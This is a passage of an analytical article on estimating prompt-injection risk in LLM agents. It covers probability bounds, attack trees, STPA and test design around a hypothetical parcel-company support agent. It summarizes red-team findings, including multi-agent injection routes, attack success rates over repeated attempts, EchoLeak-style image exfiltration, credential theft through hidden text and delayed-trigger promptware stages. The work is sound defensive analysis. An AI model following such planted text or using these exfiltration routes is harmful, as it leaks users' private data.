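Suppose a chain has three steps, and separate tests find that the agent completes each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole chain succeeds in $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of conversations. If all three steps succeed in the same conversations, the chain succeeds in 80%. If no conversation has more than one failed step, failures affect 60% of conversations and the chain succeeds in the other 40%.

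The same reasoning gives limits for any AND gate. Let $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ be the probabilities of its events. All of them can't occur together more often than the least likely one occurs alone. Each event fails to occur with probability $1 - p_i$, and the probability that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of these. Therefore

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all occur}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

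For an OR gate, at least one event occurs at least as often as the likeliest one, and no more often than the sum of them all:

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{any occurs}) \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)$$

These limits, known as Fréchet bounds, hold for any dependence between the events. *MATRA*'s grades follow the upper bound at an AND gate and the lower bound at an OR gate.

There is a way to multiply that is always correct. For steps $A$, $B$ and $C$,

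$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ once $A$ has happened. To use this formula, a tester has to measure the second step in conversations where the first has already succeeded, with everything it left in the working text. Separate tests usually start each step in a fresh conversation, and the result may differ in either direction. A model that has already read three strangers' records on a web page's instructions may keep following the page, or it may notice at that point that something is wrong.

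In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) modelled this kind of dependence for ordinary mistakes. They ran groups of four agents on question-answering tasks and fitted a statistical model in which each message changes the next agent's odds of error. The model has separate effects for correct and mistaken senders. A mistaken sender's message can lower the next agent's odds of error, because the receiving agent sometimes spots the mistake. The model raised the score for predicting which final answers were wrong by about 0.05 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smallest agents on medical questions, the predictions remained close to guessing. These runs had no attacker, and the method needs each agent's finished output, so it can assess a run afterwards but can't forecast an attack.

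### Fourteen routes through six agents

Multiplying attack rates is most tempting when a study reports a separate rate for each stage. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work, and the other agents retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. They listed 14 ways to attack the system and wrote 50 injections for each, revising those that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did something outside its permitted role.

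| Where the attack enters | Number of ways | Average success | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input | 3 | 19% | 22% |
| Results returned by tools | 4 | 43% | 48%, through retrieved documents |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 36%, through a compromised agent's response |
| The orchestrator's coordination of the others | 3 | 28% | 32%, by sending tasks to the wrong agent |

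Injections in the responses of outside services succeeded 44% of the time. For an attack that enters this way, passes between agents and then takes over the orchestrator, the bounds allow anything from 0% to 28%. Multiplying the measured rates, $0.44 \times 0.31 \times 0.28$, gives 3.8%, but this assumes that the steps are independent. The rate for messages between agents may not be the conditional probability that the formula requires. Those attacks do begin with a compromised agent, but the researchers prepared the injected messages themselves, and an agent compromised by a poisoned response might have passed on something weaker, or nothing.

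For each individual rate, Paul and Nandy ran the attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024, and reported the highest of the three results. A chain assembled from these rates could therefore describe a system that switches at each step to the model most vulnerable to that attack.

### Two screens with the same blind spot

The benefit of redundant screens also depends on how their misses overlap. Two screens that each miss 5% of attacks will together let through 0.25% if their misses are independent, 5% if they miss exactly the same attacks, and none if each catches everything the other misses. An attacker who tests wordings against both screens is looking for text that both miss.

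Paul and Nandy's results allow a partial check because they tested four defences separately and then together. The defences were cryptographic signatures on messages between agents, filters at each agent's boundary, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual communication. If the defences were independent, the share of successful attacks that remained with all four in place would be the product of the shares that remained with each alone. The third column gives this product.

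| Where the attack enters | No added defences | All four, if independent | All four, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input | 19% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator | 28% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The defences worked better together than independence predicts in the first three rows, but worse against attacks on the orchestrator. The monitor alone reduced the success rate of those attacks to 4.5%, and adding the other three defences reduced it only to 3.4%, although each of them had stopped a good share of attacks when used alone. Most attacks that got past the monitor apparently also got past the rest. The evidence is weak because that row has only 150 injections, so the gap between the predicted 1.3% and the measured 3.4% is about three attacks.

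Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Their results by category give 3.2% when the 14 attack methods are weighted equally, as they describe. Either figure would be a large improvement, but they tested only a fixed set of injections. They cite a review by Maloyan and Namiot in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. Two of their defences, the signatures and the tool permissions, do not depend on recognising hostile text, so they are more likely to keep working when the attacker adapts.

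The simplest way to deal with dependence between safeguards is to test them together. VentureBeat reports that Meta's two screens, one that classifies incoming text and one that audits the agent's behaviour, together reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. The second figure already includes the effect of any overlap between the screens on those attacks, so the overlap doesn't have to be guessed, though it may be different for future attacks.

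### One per cent, a hundred times

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. If the attempts all succeed or all fail together, the chance stays at 1%. The upper OR-gate bound is 100%, which would be reached if exactly one of the hundred emails always worked and the attacker did not know which.

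Published results give attack rates for real models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides the figures for Opus 4.5. The figures for Opus 4.6 are for its graphical interface without added safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | As measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
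| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all far above the rate for one attempt, but below the rate predicted by assuming that attempts are independent. They are probably lower than predicted because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. For example, if each attempt succeeds 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate per attempt is 1%. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had a 1% chance, because more attempts don't help in the resistant half.

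Hofer and colleagues found the same unevenness in GPT-5. Their four separately generated universal injections, each tried six times, succeeded 4.7% of the time on average and defeated 30% of the task pairs at least once. If all 24 attempts on each pair had been independent and equally likely to work, about 69% of the pairs would have been defeated. Injections written for one particular task had nearly the same average rate, 4.5%, but defeated only about 14% of the pairs, so they worked more reliably on fewer targets. The average rate hides this difference, which would matter a great deal to a company whose own task is among the vulnerable ones.

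The parcel company has one agent, which corresponds to one scenario in the benchmark, or perhaps a few. A benchmark result of 2.0% within 15 attempts could mean that attacks have a 2% chance of succeeding against every agent, or that they succeed nearly every time against one agent in fifty. The company can't tell from the benchmark which kind of agent it has. An attacker can find out by sending emails, and can reuse a wording that works until someone notices.

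Safeguards also look weaker against repeated attempts. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, stopping a little over a quarter of the campaigns that would otherwise have worked.

### The argument over using numbers

Opponents of numerical assessment object that the next email won't be drawn from a fixed population of attacks. A valve's failure rate summarises many similar valves in similar use, whereas a benchmark's attack success rate depends on which attacks someone chose to include. Publishing a successful injection also changes how often attacks succeed, because other attackers copy it and developers train the next model to resist it, while publishing a valve's failure rate doesn't change that rate. A precise figure may also discourage a manager from asking where it came from.

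Supporters of using measured rates can reply that refusing to use numbers discards information. The worst-case assumption treats Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 identically, although attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a third of scenarios within ten attempts and against Opus 5 in 2% within 15. Even if the tests differed, few people would choose the older model for an agent with access to customers' records. Coarse grades also discard information, because a drop in the attack success rate from 3.77% to 0.21% on the same test may leave the grade at "low" while reducing the expected number of successes by a factor of 18.

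Expected numbers also have the advantage of not requiring independence. If outsiders send the company 10,000 planted emails in a year and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the company should expect 20 successes, even if the attempts depend on one another. Dependence affects how the successes are spread over time. There might be about 20 every year, or none for many years and then thousands when somebody finds a wording that works, and the company would need to prepare differently for each pattern. The estimate of 20 is reliable only if the emails resemble the attacks in the test.

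The supporters are right that measured attack rates can help compare models. If two models face the same attacks, with the same tools and number of attempts, the difference between their rates is evidence for choosing one over the other, though the results for Sol and Luna are a reason to use more than one test. The opponents are also right that these rates aren't forecasts, because none of them is the probability that the parcel company will lose a record next year.

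A measured rate can also serve as a lower bound on vulnerability. If a tester's attacks succeed 2% of the time, an attacker with the same skill, access and number of tries can expect about the same rate, and a better attacker can succeed more often. The rate isn't a lower bound on the risk from all incoming email, because most senders are not attackers and many attackers are less skilled than the tester.

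### Intervals in the parcel company's tree

The analyst can therefore replace a single probability in a tree with an interval. The bounds derived above show which measurements would make that interval narrow enough to use. When events are rare, the interval is narrow for an OR gate and wide for an AND gate. Suppose the company builds a test copy of its agent, filled with invented customers, and tries three complete chains from the planted text to a record arriving on a test server. They succeed 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the time. The probability that at least one works is between 2% and 3.5%, before allowing for sampling error. If the company instead measured each step separately and found rates below 10%, the lower limit for each chain would be zero and the upper limit would be the rate of its rarest step. Testing complete chains takes more work, but the results account for the dependence between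 steps.

The upper limit of 3.5% applies only to attackers no better than the company's testers. To allow for better attackers, the analyst can give $M$ an interval from the measured 2% up to 100%, the worst-case value. If the agent has no other barriers, the interval for the whole chain is equally wide, which makes it almost useless.

A control outside the model makes the range of possible probabilities much narrower. Suppose the software that limits `read_record` to the customer whose case is open fails in 0.1% of attempts. The damage-report chain requires both $M$ and that failure, so its probability per attempt is at most 0.1%, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. The analyst can set this limit without knowing how persuasive next year's attackers will be. But the 0.1% rate must also hold when an attacker is trying to cause the failure. If the failures come from forged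 sender addresses, someone who knows how to forge one can cause the failure every time, and the upper limit returns to 100%.

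## What evidence is there that structured analysis finds the chains that matter?

A probability limit on the damage-report chain does not protect against attackers who use a chain the analyst never listed. Supporters of structured analysis claim that it finds chains that work, that it finds chains that testing misses, and that companies that act on it suffer less harm. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, thin for the second and almost absent for the third.

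The best evidence that listed chains can work is that Zhao and colleagues got nine of their ten chains to leak data, and that Jung and colleagues' simulation produced harmful outcomes. But both teams tested only chains their own methods produced, so the results don't show how many working chains those methods missed.

### Three known attacks in hindsight

One way to look for omissions is to check whether an analyst could have listed attacks that other people found. The next table does this for three attacks from 2025. The GitHub and Antigravity cases are the ones Willison described.

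| Attack | Events in general terms | Method that could have listed it | Assumption that could have hidden it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), on Microsoft Copilot | An outsider's email enters the working text. The model gathers private data and puts it in an image address, which loads without a click. | A tree that includes image loading among the exits | Images load only from approved addresses, so that exit is closed. |
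| Private code leaked through a GitHub connector | Planted text in a public issue makes the agent publish private code. | Grouping by capability, applied to each function of the connector | The connector is a single trusted tool. |
| Credentials stolen through Google's Antigravity | Nearly invisible text in an online guide makes the agent send credentials and code to the attacker's site. | A data-flow map of everything the agent reads and every address it can request | Technical documentation is safe to read, and the developer would notice anything odd in it. |

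An allow-list of approved addresses is a real control, but it can be bypassed if an approved service will pass a request on to another server. *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (Schneider, 2026) therefore suggests that tests of such a list include requests that use an allowed domain as a relay.

All three attacks fit methods that existed before them, but this test is very easy to pass when the attack is already known. Anyone who knows that the data left through an image will remember to put images in the tree. The parcel company's analyst, who didn't know the attack in advance, left out the chat reply, which is a more obvious way for data to leave. An analyst could also "find" every attack by pairing every source with every sink, so a success means little unless we know how long the list was.

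A fairer test would use design documents written before anyone disclosed an attack. Attacks would later have been reported on some of the systems but not others, and the analysts would not know which. The researchers would count the entries each analyst listed and how many of them were real chains. Famous cases such as EchoLeak would be poor test material because most security analysts have heard of them and a language model's training data may include accounts of them.

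### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) provide a larger sample, of 36 prominent studies and incidents, in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. One co-author, Schneier, described attack trees in 1999. They argue that prompt injection has become a way to deliver malware, which they call promptware, and divide an attack into seven stages. The last column below compares these stages with the parcel company's tree.

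| Stage | What happens | Matching event in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the working text. | $E_1$, $E_2$ or $E_3$ |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse. | Part of $M$ |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the agent find out what it can reach. | None |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in documents that the agent retrieves later. | $E_2$ |
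| Command and control | The attacker sends the compromised agent further instructions. | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users. | None |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted, such as stolen data. | $R$ with $X_1$, $X_2$ or $X_3$ |

The empty row for reconnaissance shows a gap in the tree. In the damage-report chain, the attacker's page lists three other customers' numbers, but the analyst never asked how the attacker got them. Anyone can guess them if the company numbers its customers in sequence. If the numbers are long and random, the attacker needs another step to get them, and the company has a barrier it had not counted.

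Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages, so a stage with no event isn't always an omission. For example, an attacker may not need to overcome a refusal if the planted text contains an instruction the model would follow anyway, such as to open a link.

They also describe a delayed attack, in which planted text tells the agent to act when the user later says "thanks". This can defeat a design that fixes the agent's plan before it reads untrusted data, because the harmful action begins in a later turn with a new plan. If the parcel company disabled the exits only while the agent answered the message containing the planted text, the attacker could wait for the customer's next message. An analyst who writes the time into each event, as the *Fault Tree Handbook* recommends, would be more likely to notice this.

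Brodt and colleagues report in their abstract that at least 21 documented attacks went through four or more stages. In their introduction, they report at least 15 against production systems, and this narrower wording may explain the lower count. On either count, multi-stage attacks are common in the sample, so an analysis that looks only for the initial injection would miss much of what attackers do.

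The sample can't show how common such attacks are, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and elaborate attacks are more likely than simple ones to become prominent. This selection could exaggerate the growth they report over three years, from three-stage attacks to five-stage ones. They also set out to describe attacks, not to test whether an analyst would have predicted them.

### Does analysis find what testing misses?

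Peters-Gill and colleagues found a chain running between agents that CaMeL protected separately, which is the clearest example of a chain that ordinary testing could miss. It shows that reasoning about structure can find a chain even when a system scores well on a benchmark, but we can't tell from one example how often it does so.

Testing can find what analysis misses, such as an image request that wasn't in any diagram. To compare the two methods, researchers would need to give a team of analysts and a team of testers the same agent and the same number of hours.

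Controlled experiments in other industries usually compare one kind of analysis with another. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, fault trees and FMEA to derive software safety requirements for train doors, aircraft collision avoidance and antilock brakes. Comparing the methods on the same three systems is much better than comparing case studies by different people. But the results are hard to apply to an agent, whichever method yields the most requirements, because the students were not experienced safety engineers, the systems had no language model in them, and deriving a requirement does not necessarily prevent an accident.

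None of the studies of agents described earlier gave the same system to teams using different methods and counted what each team found. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds more causes of accidents than older methods, but they developed STPA, and a higher count may include many causes that don't matter. Hong and colleagues produced a very long list for a hiking application, but the length of a list isn't a measure of how dangerous the system is.

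A company could get a rough estimate of what both approaches miss by comparing their results. If analysts find $a$ working chains, testers find $b$, and $m$ chains are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a \times b}{m}$$

With 15 chains from the analysts, 12 from the testers and 9 in common, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 18 between them, so about two remain. The formula assumes that whether one team finds a chain doesn't affect the other team's chance of finding it. But both teams will probably find the obvious chains and miss the obscure ones, so more than two are likely to remain.

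### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA takes a lot of work, which is one reason to consider using a language model for it. With four kinds of unsafe control action for each command and four types of scenario for each unsafe action, an analyst could have to examine 24 unsafe actions and 96 scenarios for the support agent's six tools. An analysis that took less work would also be easier to repeat after every change.

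*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. It compared ChatGPT's lists of unsafe control actions with published analyses by human experts. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe actions but missed some of the experts'. When taken through the steps one at a time, it found all of the experts' unsafe actions and some new ones. It did best when experts reviewed each answer before asking the next question.

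That result is more favourable to the combination than to the model, because the experts contributed their own knowledge and spent more time. Prompts written specifically for STPA raised the proportion of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with unguided questions, but they produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe actions per command than a general-purpose template. An analyst looking for injection chains might prefer the template's longer list, since it is easier to delete a wrong entry than to notice a missing one.

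In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system from the *STPA Handbook*. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions that GPT-4o generated as correct and useful, along with 49 of the 50 loss scenarios. In earlier studies that the paper cites, about half of such outputs or fewer were correct.

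The near-perfect score for scenarios is hard to accept. The prompt included hazards that the handbook used to illustrate other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to those. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data because of a communication error, although the system being analyzed was an aircraft's brakes. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful. That leaves 27 scenarios that were both useful and linked to the right system's hazards. If the parcel company's staff reviewed a model's output as generously, they could approve a long list of scenarios without learning much about their own agent.

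Raeisdanaei and colleagues also tested whether the model could link hazards to losses, using 75 possible pairs from the handbook. It found every link in the handbook but added others, and in the radiation therapy example only half of its links matched the handbook's. Some of the additions were reasonable, such as linking unnecessary exposure of a bystander to physical injury, so a few of the apparent errors may be omissions in the handbook. However, the handbook is public and may have been in the model's training data.

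*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) addresses a different danger, that the analysing tool is itself unsafe. The tool it describes creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also draws up the list of controllers, so it can still leave one out.

The researchers had the tool analyse its own design and checked whether the output covered 21 principles for good analysis and eight for governing the tool, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A pair of strong models covered 18 of the 21 and all eight, while a weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. The models' instructions already contained the principles, although the researchers describe the result as deriving them from the design. Two controls make the result more convincing.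 The weaker pair covered none of the eight governance principles when it analysed hardware with the same instructions, and it still covered an average of 4.7 of them with no principles in its instructions.

A separate experiment used 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards. Adding the 21 principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

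Given the same description of the tool, four models listed between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions. A longer list was not necessarily better, because the measure of coverage searched the text for keywords and favoured longer outputs. In an earlier experiment, coverage jumped with the strongest set of principles, but the jump disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under controlled settings. They also report that no practising safety engineers scored the analyses.

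None of these three studies measured whether a model finds working injection chains. To test this directly, researchers could build several known chains into a copy of an agent, including some that use less obvious routes such as a help article. They would give the model the agent's design documents, then try the chains it proposes on the copy.

### From leaves to tests and back

Analysis and testing work better together than either does alone, because testers can use the tree to choose which events to test, then use the results to find errors in the tree. Schneider proposes small tests of individual events, in which the tester goes straight to a control without carrying out the rest of the attack. He prioritizes controls that many paths share, controls with no backup and controls whose results vary between tries. The parcel company could test four of its events as follows.

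| Event | Test | How the result could change the tree |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$: the agent reads a record from outside the case | Call `read_record` directly with another customer's number while a case is open. | If it returns the record, every chain that the limit was meant to stop is open again. |
| $E_2$: planted text comes back in an article | Save a case containing a distinctive sentence, then search for it in later sessions. | If the sentence also turns up somewhere else, that place is a new entry. |
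| $X_3$: an image link carries data out | Put an image address containing a unique code in a reply, and watch a test server. | If another program also requests the address, that program is a new exit. |
| $M$: the model follows planted text | Send many differently worded emails to a test copy. | The result changes the estimate for this model but adds or removes no path. |

The first three tests don't depend on persuading the model, so a few careful attempts can show whether a route is open in the tested configuration. Tests of $M$ need many attempts. Schneider considers 30 to 50 enough for a rough estimate of the success rate at an unimportant event. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence. With 50 failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 6%.

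Testing events separately can't prove that a whole chain works. Schneider illustrates this with a hypothetical email assistant whose classifier lets through 15% of attempts to change the assistant's goal. A person must then approve each outgoing email, but the screen shows only the proposed action, not the reason for it. A test of the approval button alone would pass, because no email leaves without a click. The path is still dangerous, because the reviewer can't tell that an outsider asked for the email. Schneider recommends testing the paths with the worst consequences from start to finish.

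He also labels each event with the evidence behind it, ranging from "assumed" through a design review, a laboratory test and a complete test of the path to repeated tests across versions. The labels would help the parcel company's managers, who would otherwise see an untested image filter and a thoroughly tested record limit drawn the same way.

Ordinary bug reports can supply leaves that no security test would reveal. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. The most common causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in software that a project relied on (21.9%). Faulty date conversions also recurred, producing wrong times. At the parcel company, that fault could make the agent announce a delivery after the date had passed, with no attacker involved. Most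 of the 145 developers surveyed said the list covered the faults they had met. But the list came from problems that someone had reported and fixed, so it would miss leaks that nobody noticed.

The parts of the analysis that need redoing depend on what changed in the agent. A new model version makes the old tests of $M$ out of date but doesn't change the sources, exits or permissions. A new tool can add entries and exits. A new permission can connect entries and exits that were previously separate or, as with customers' delivery notes, turn an existing tool into an entry. Schneider suggests repeating tests of the most important events after a change to the model, the tools or the standing instructions. The parcel company would also need to check the tree, because the old tests can't reveal a path that didn't exist when they were written.

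### What six government agencies recommend

Government security agencies now recommend much of this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre and five other agencies, two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA, one of the American agencies, announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026). The New Zealand page for the same document gives the date as 1 May (NCSC-NZ, 2026).

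The agencies say that examining components one at a time is insufficient because risks often come from how they interact. They recommend STPA and its security version for systems being designed as well as those in use. For past incidents, they recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes across the whole system. The parcel company could use CAST after a leak to find out why nobody had put the chain in the tree.

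ASD's ACSC and the other agencies also say that developers should use threat models to choose test scenarios, and should test agents under different conditions, including changes in the model, the tools and access to resources such as web search. In one of their scenarios, a support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so an attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use the old approvals to reach customers' accounts, billing and refunds. An analyst who wrote "the agent has permission" as a single event would miss the difference between permission at the start and permission at the time of the call.

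The agencies recommend STPA based on an argument about how agents fail. They give no measurements of what the method finds. They also say that many current evaluations give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use. These weaknesses are a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but they also make it harder to check whether an analysis was right.

The agencies' strictest advice in the guidance is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The parcel company's agent reads customers' names and addresses, so if the company followed this advice, it would keep the agent away from those records, however thorough its hazard analysis.

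### Does acting on the analysis reduce harm?

The Google pilot that Mylius describes is the closest thing to evidence of reduced harm, but its figure for preventable incidents was estimated after the incidents, and the pilot did not concern attacks. Schneider's proposal for testing trees includes a worked example but no results from companies that adopted it.

Direct evidence would be difficult to collect because serious losses are rare. Suppose 1% of companies with a support agent lose customer records in a year, and structured analysis halves that to 0.5%. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need roughly this many companies in each group:

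$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

Researchers also could not simply compare companies that chose to do an analysis with companies that did not, because those that chose it probably have more security staff and give their agents fewer permissions. They may also detect more leaks, which would make the analysis look harmful.

A single company can collect weaker evidence without waiting for a disaster. Whenever a tester, customer or attacker finds a chain that works, the parcel company can check the dated version of its tree and record whether the chain was already there. If it was there and nobody had closed it, the company needs to act faster on what it knows. If it was missing, the analyst can look for the assumption that led to the omission and for other chains that depend on the same assumption.
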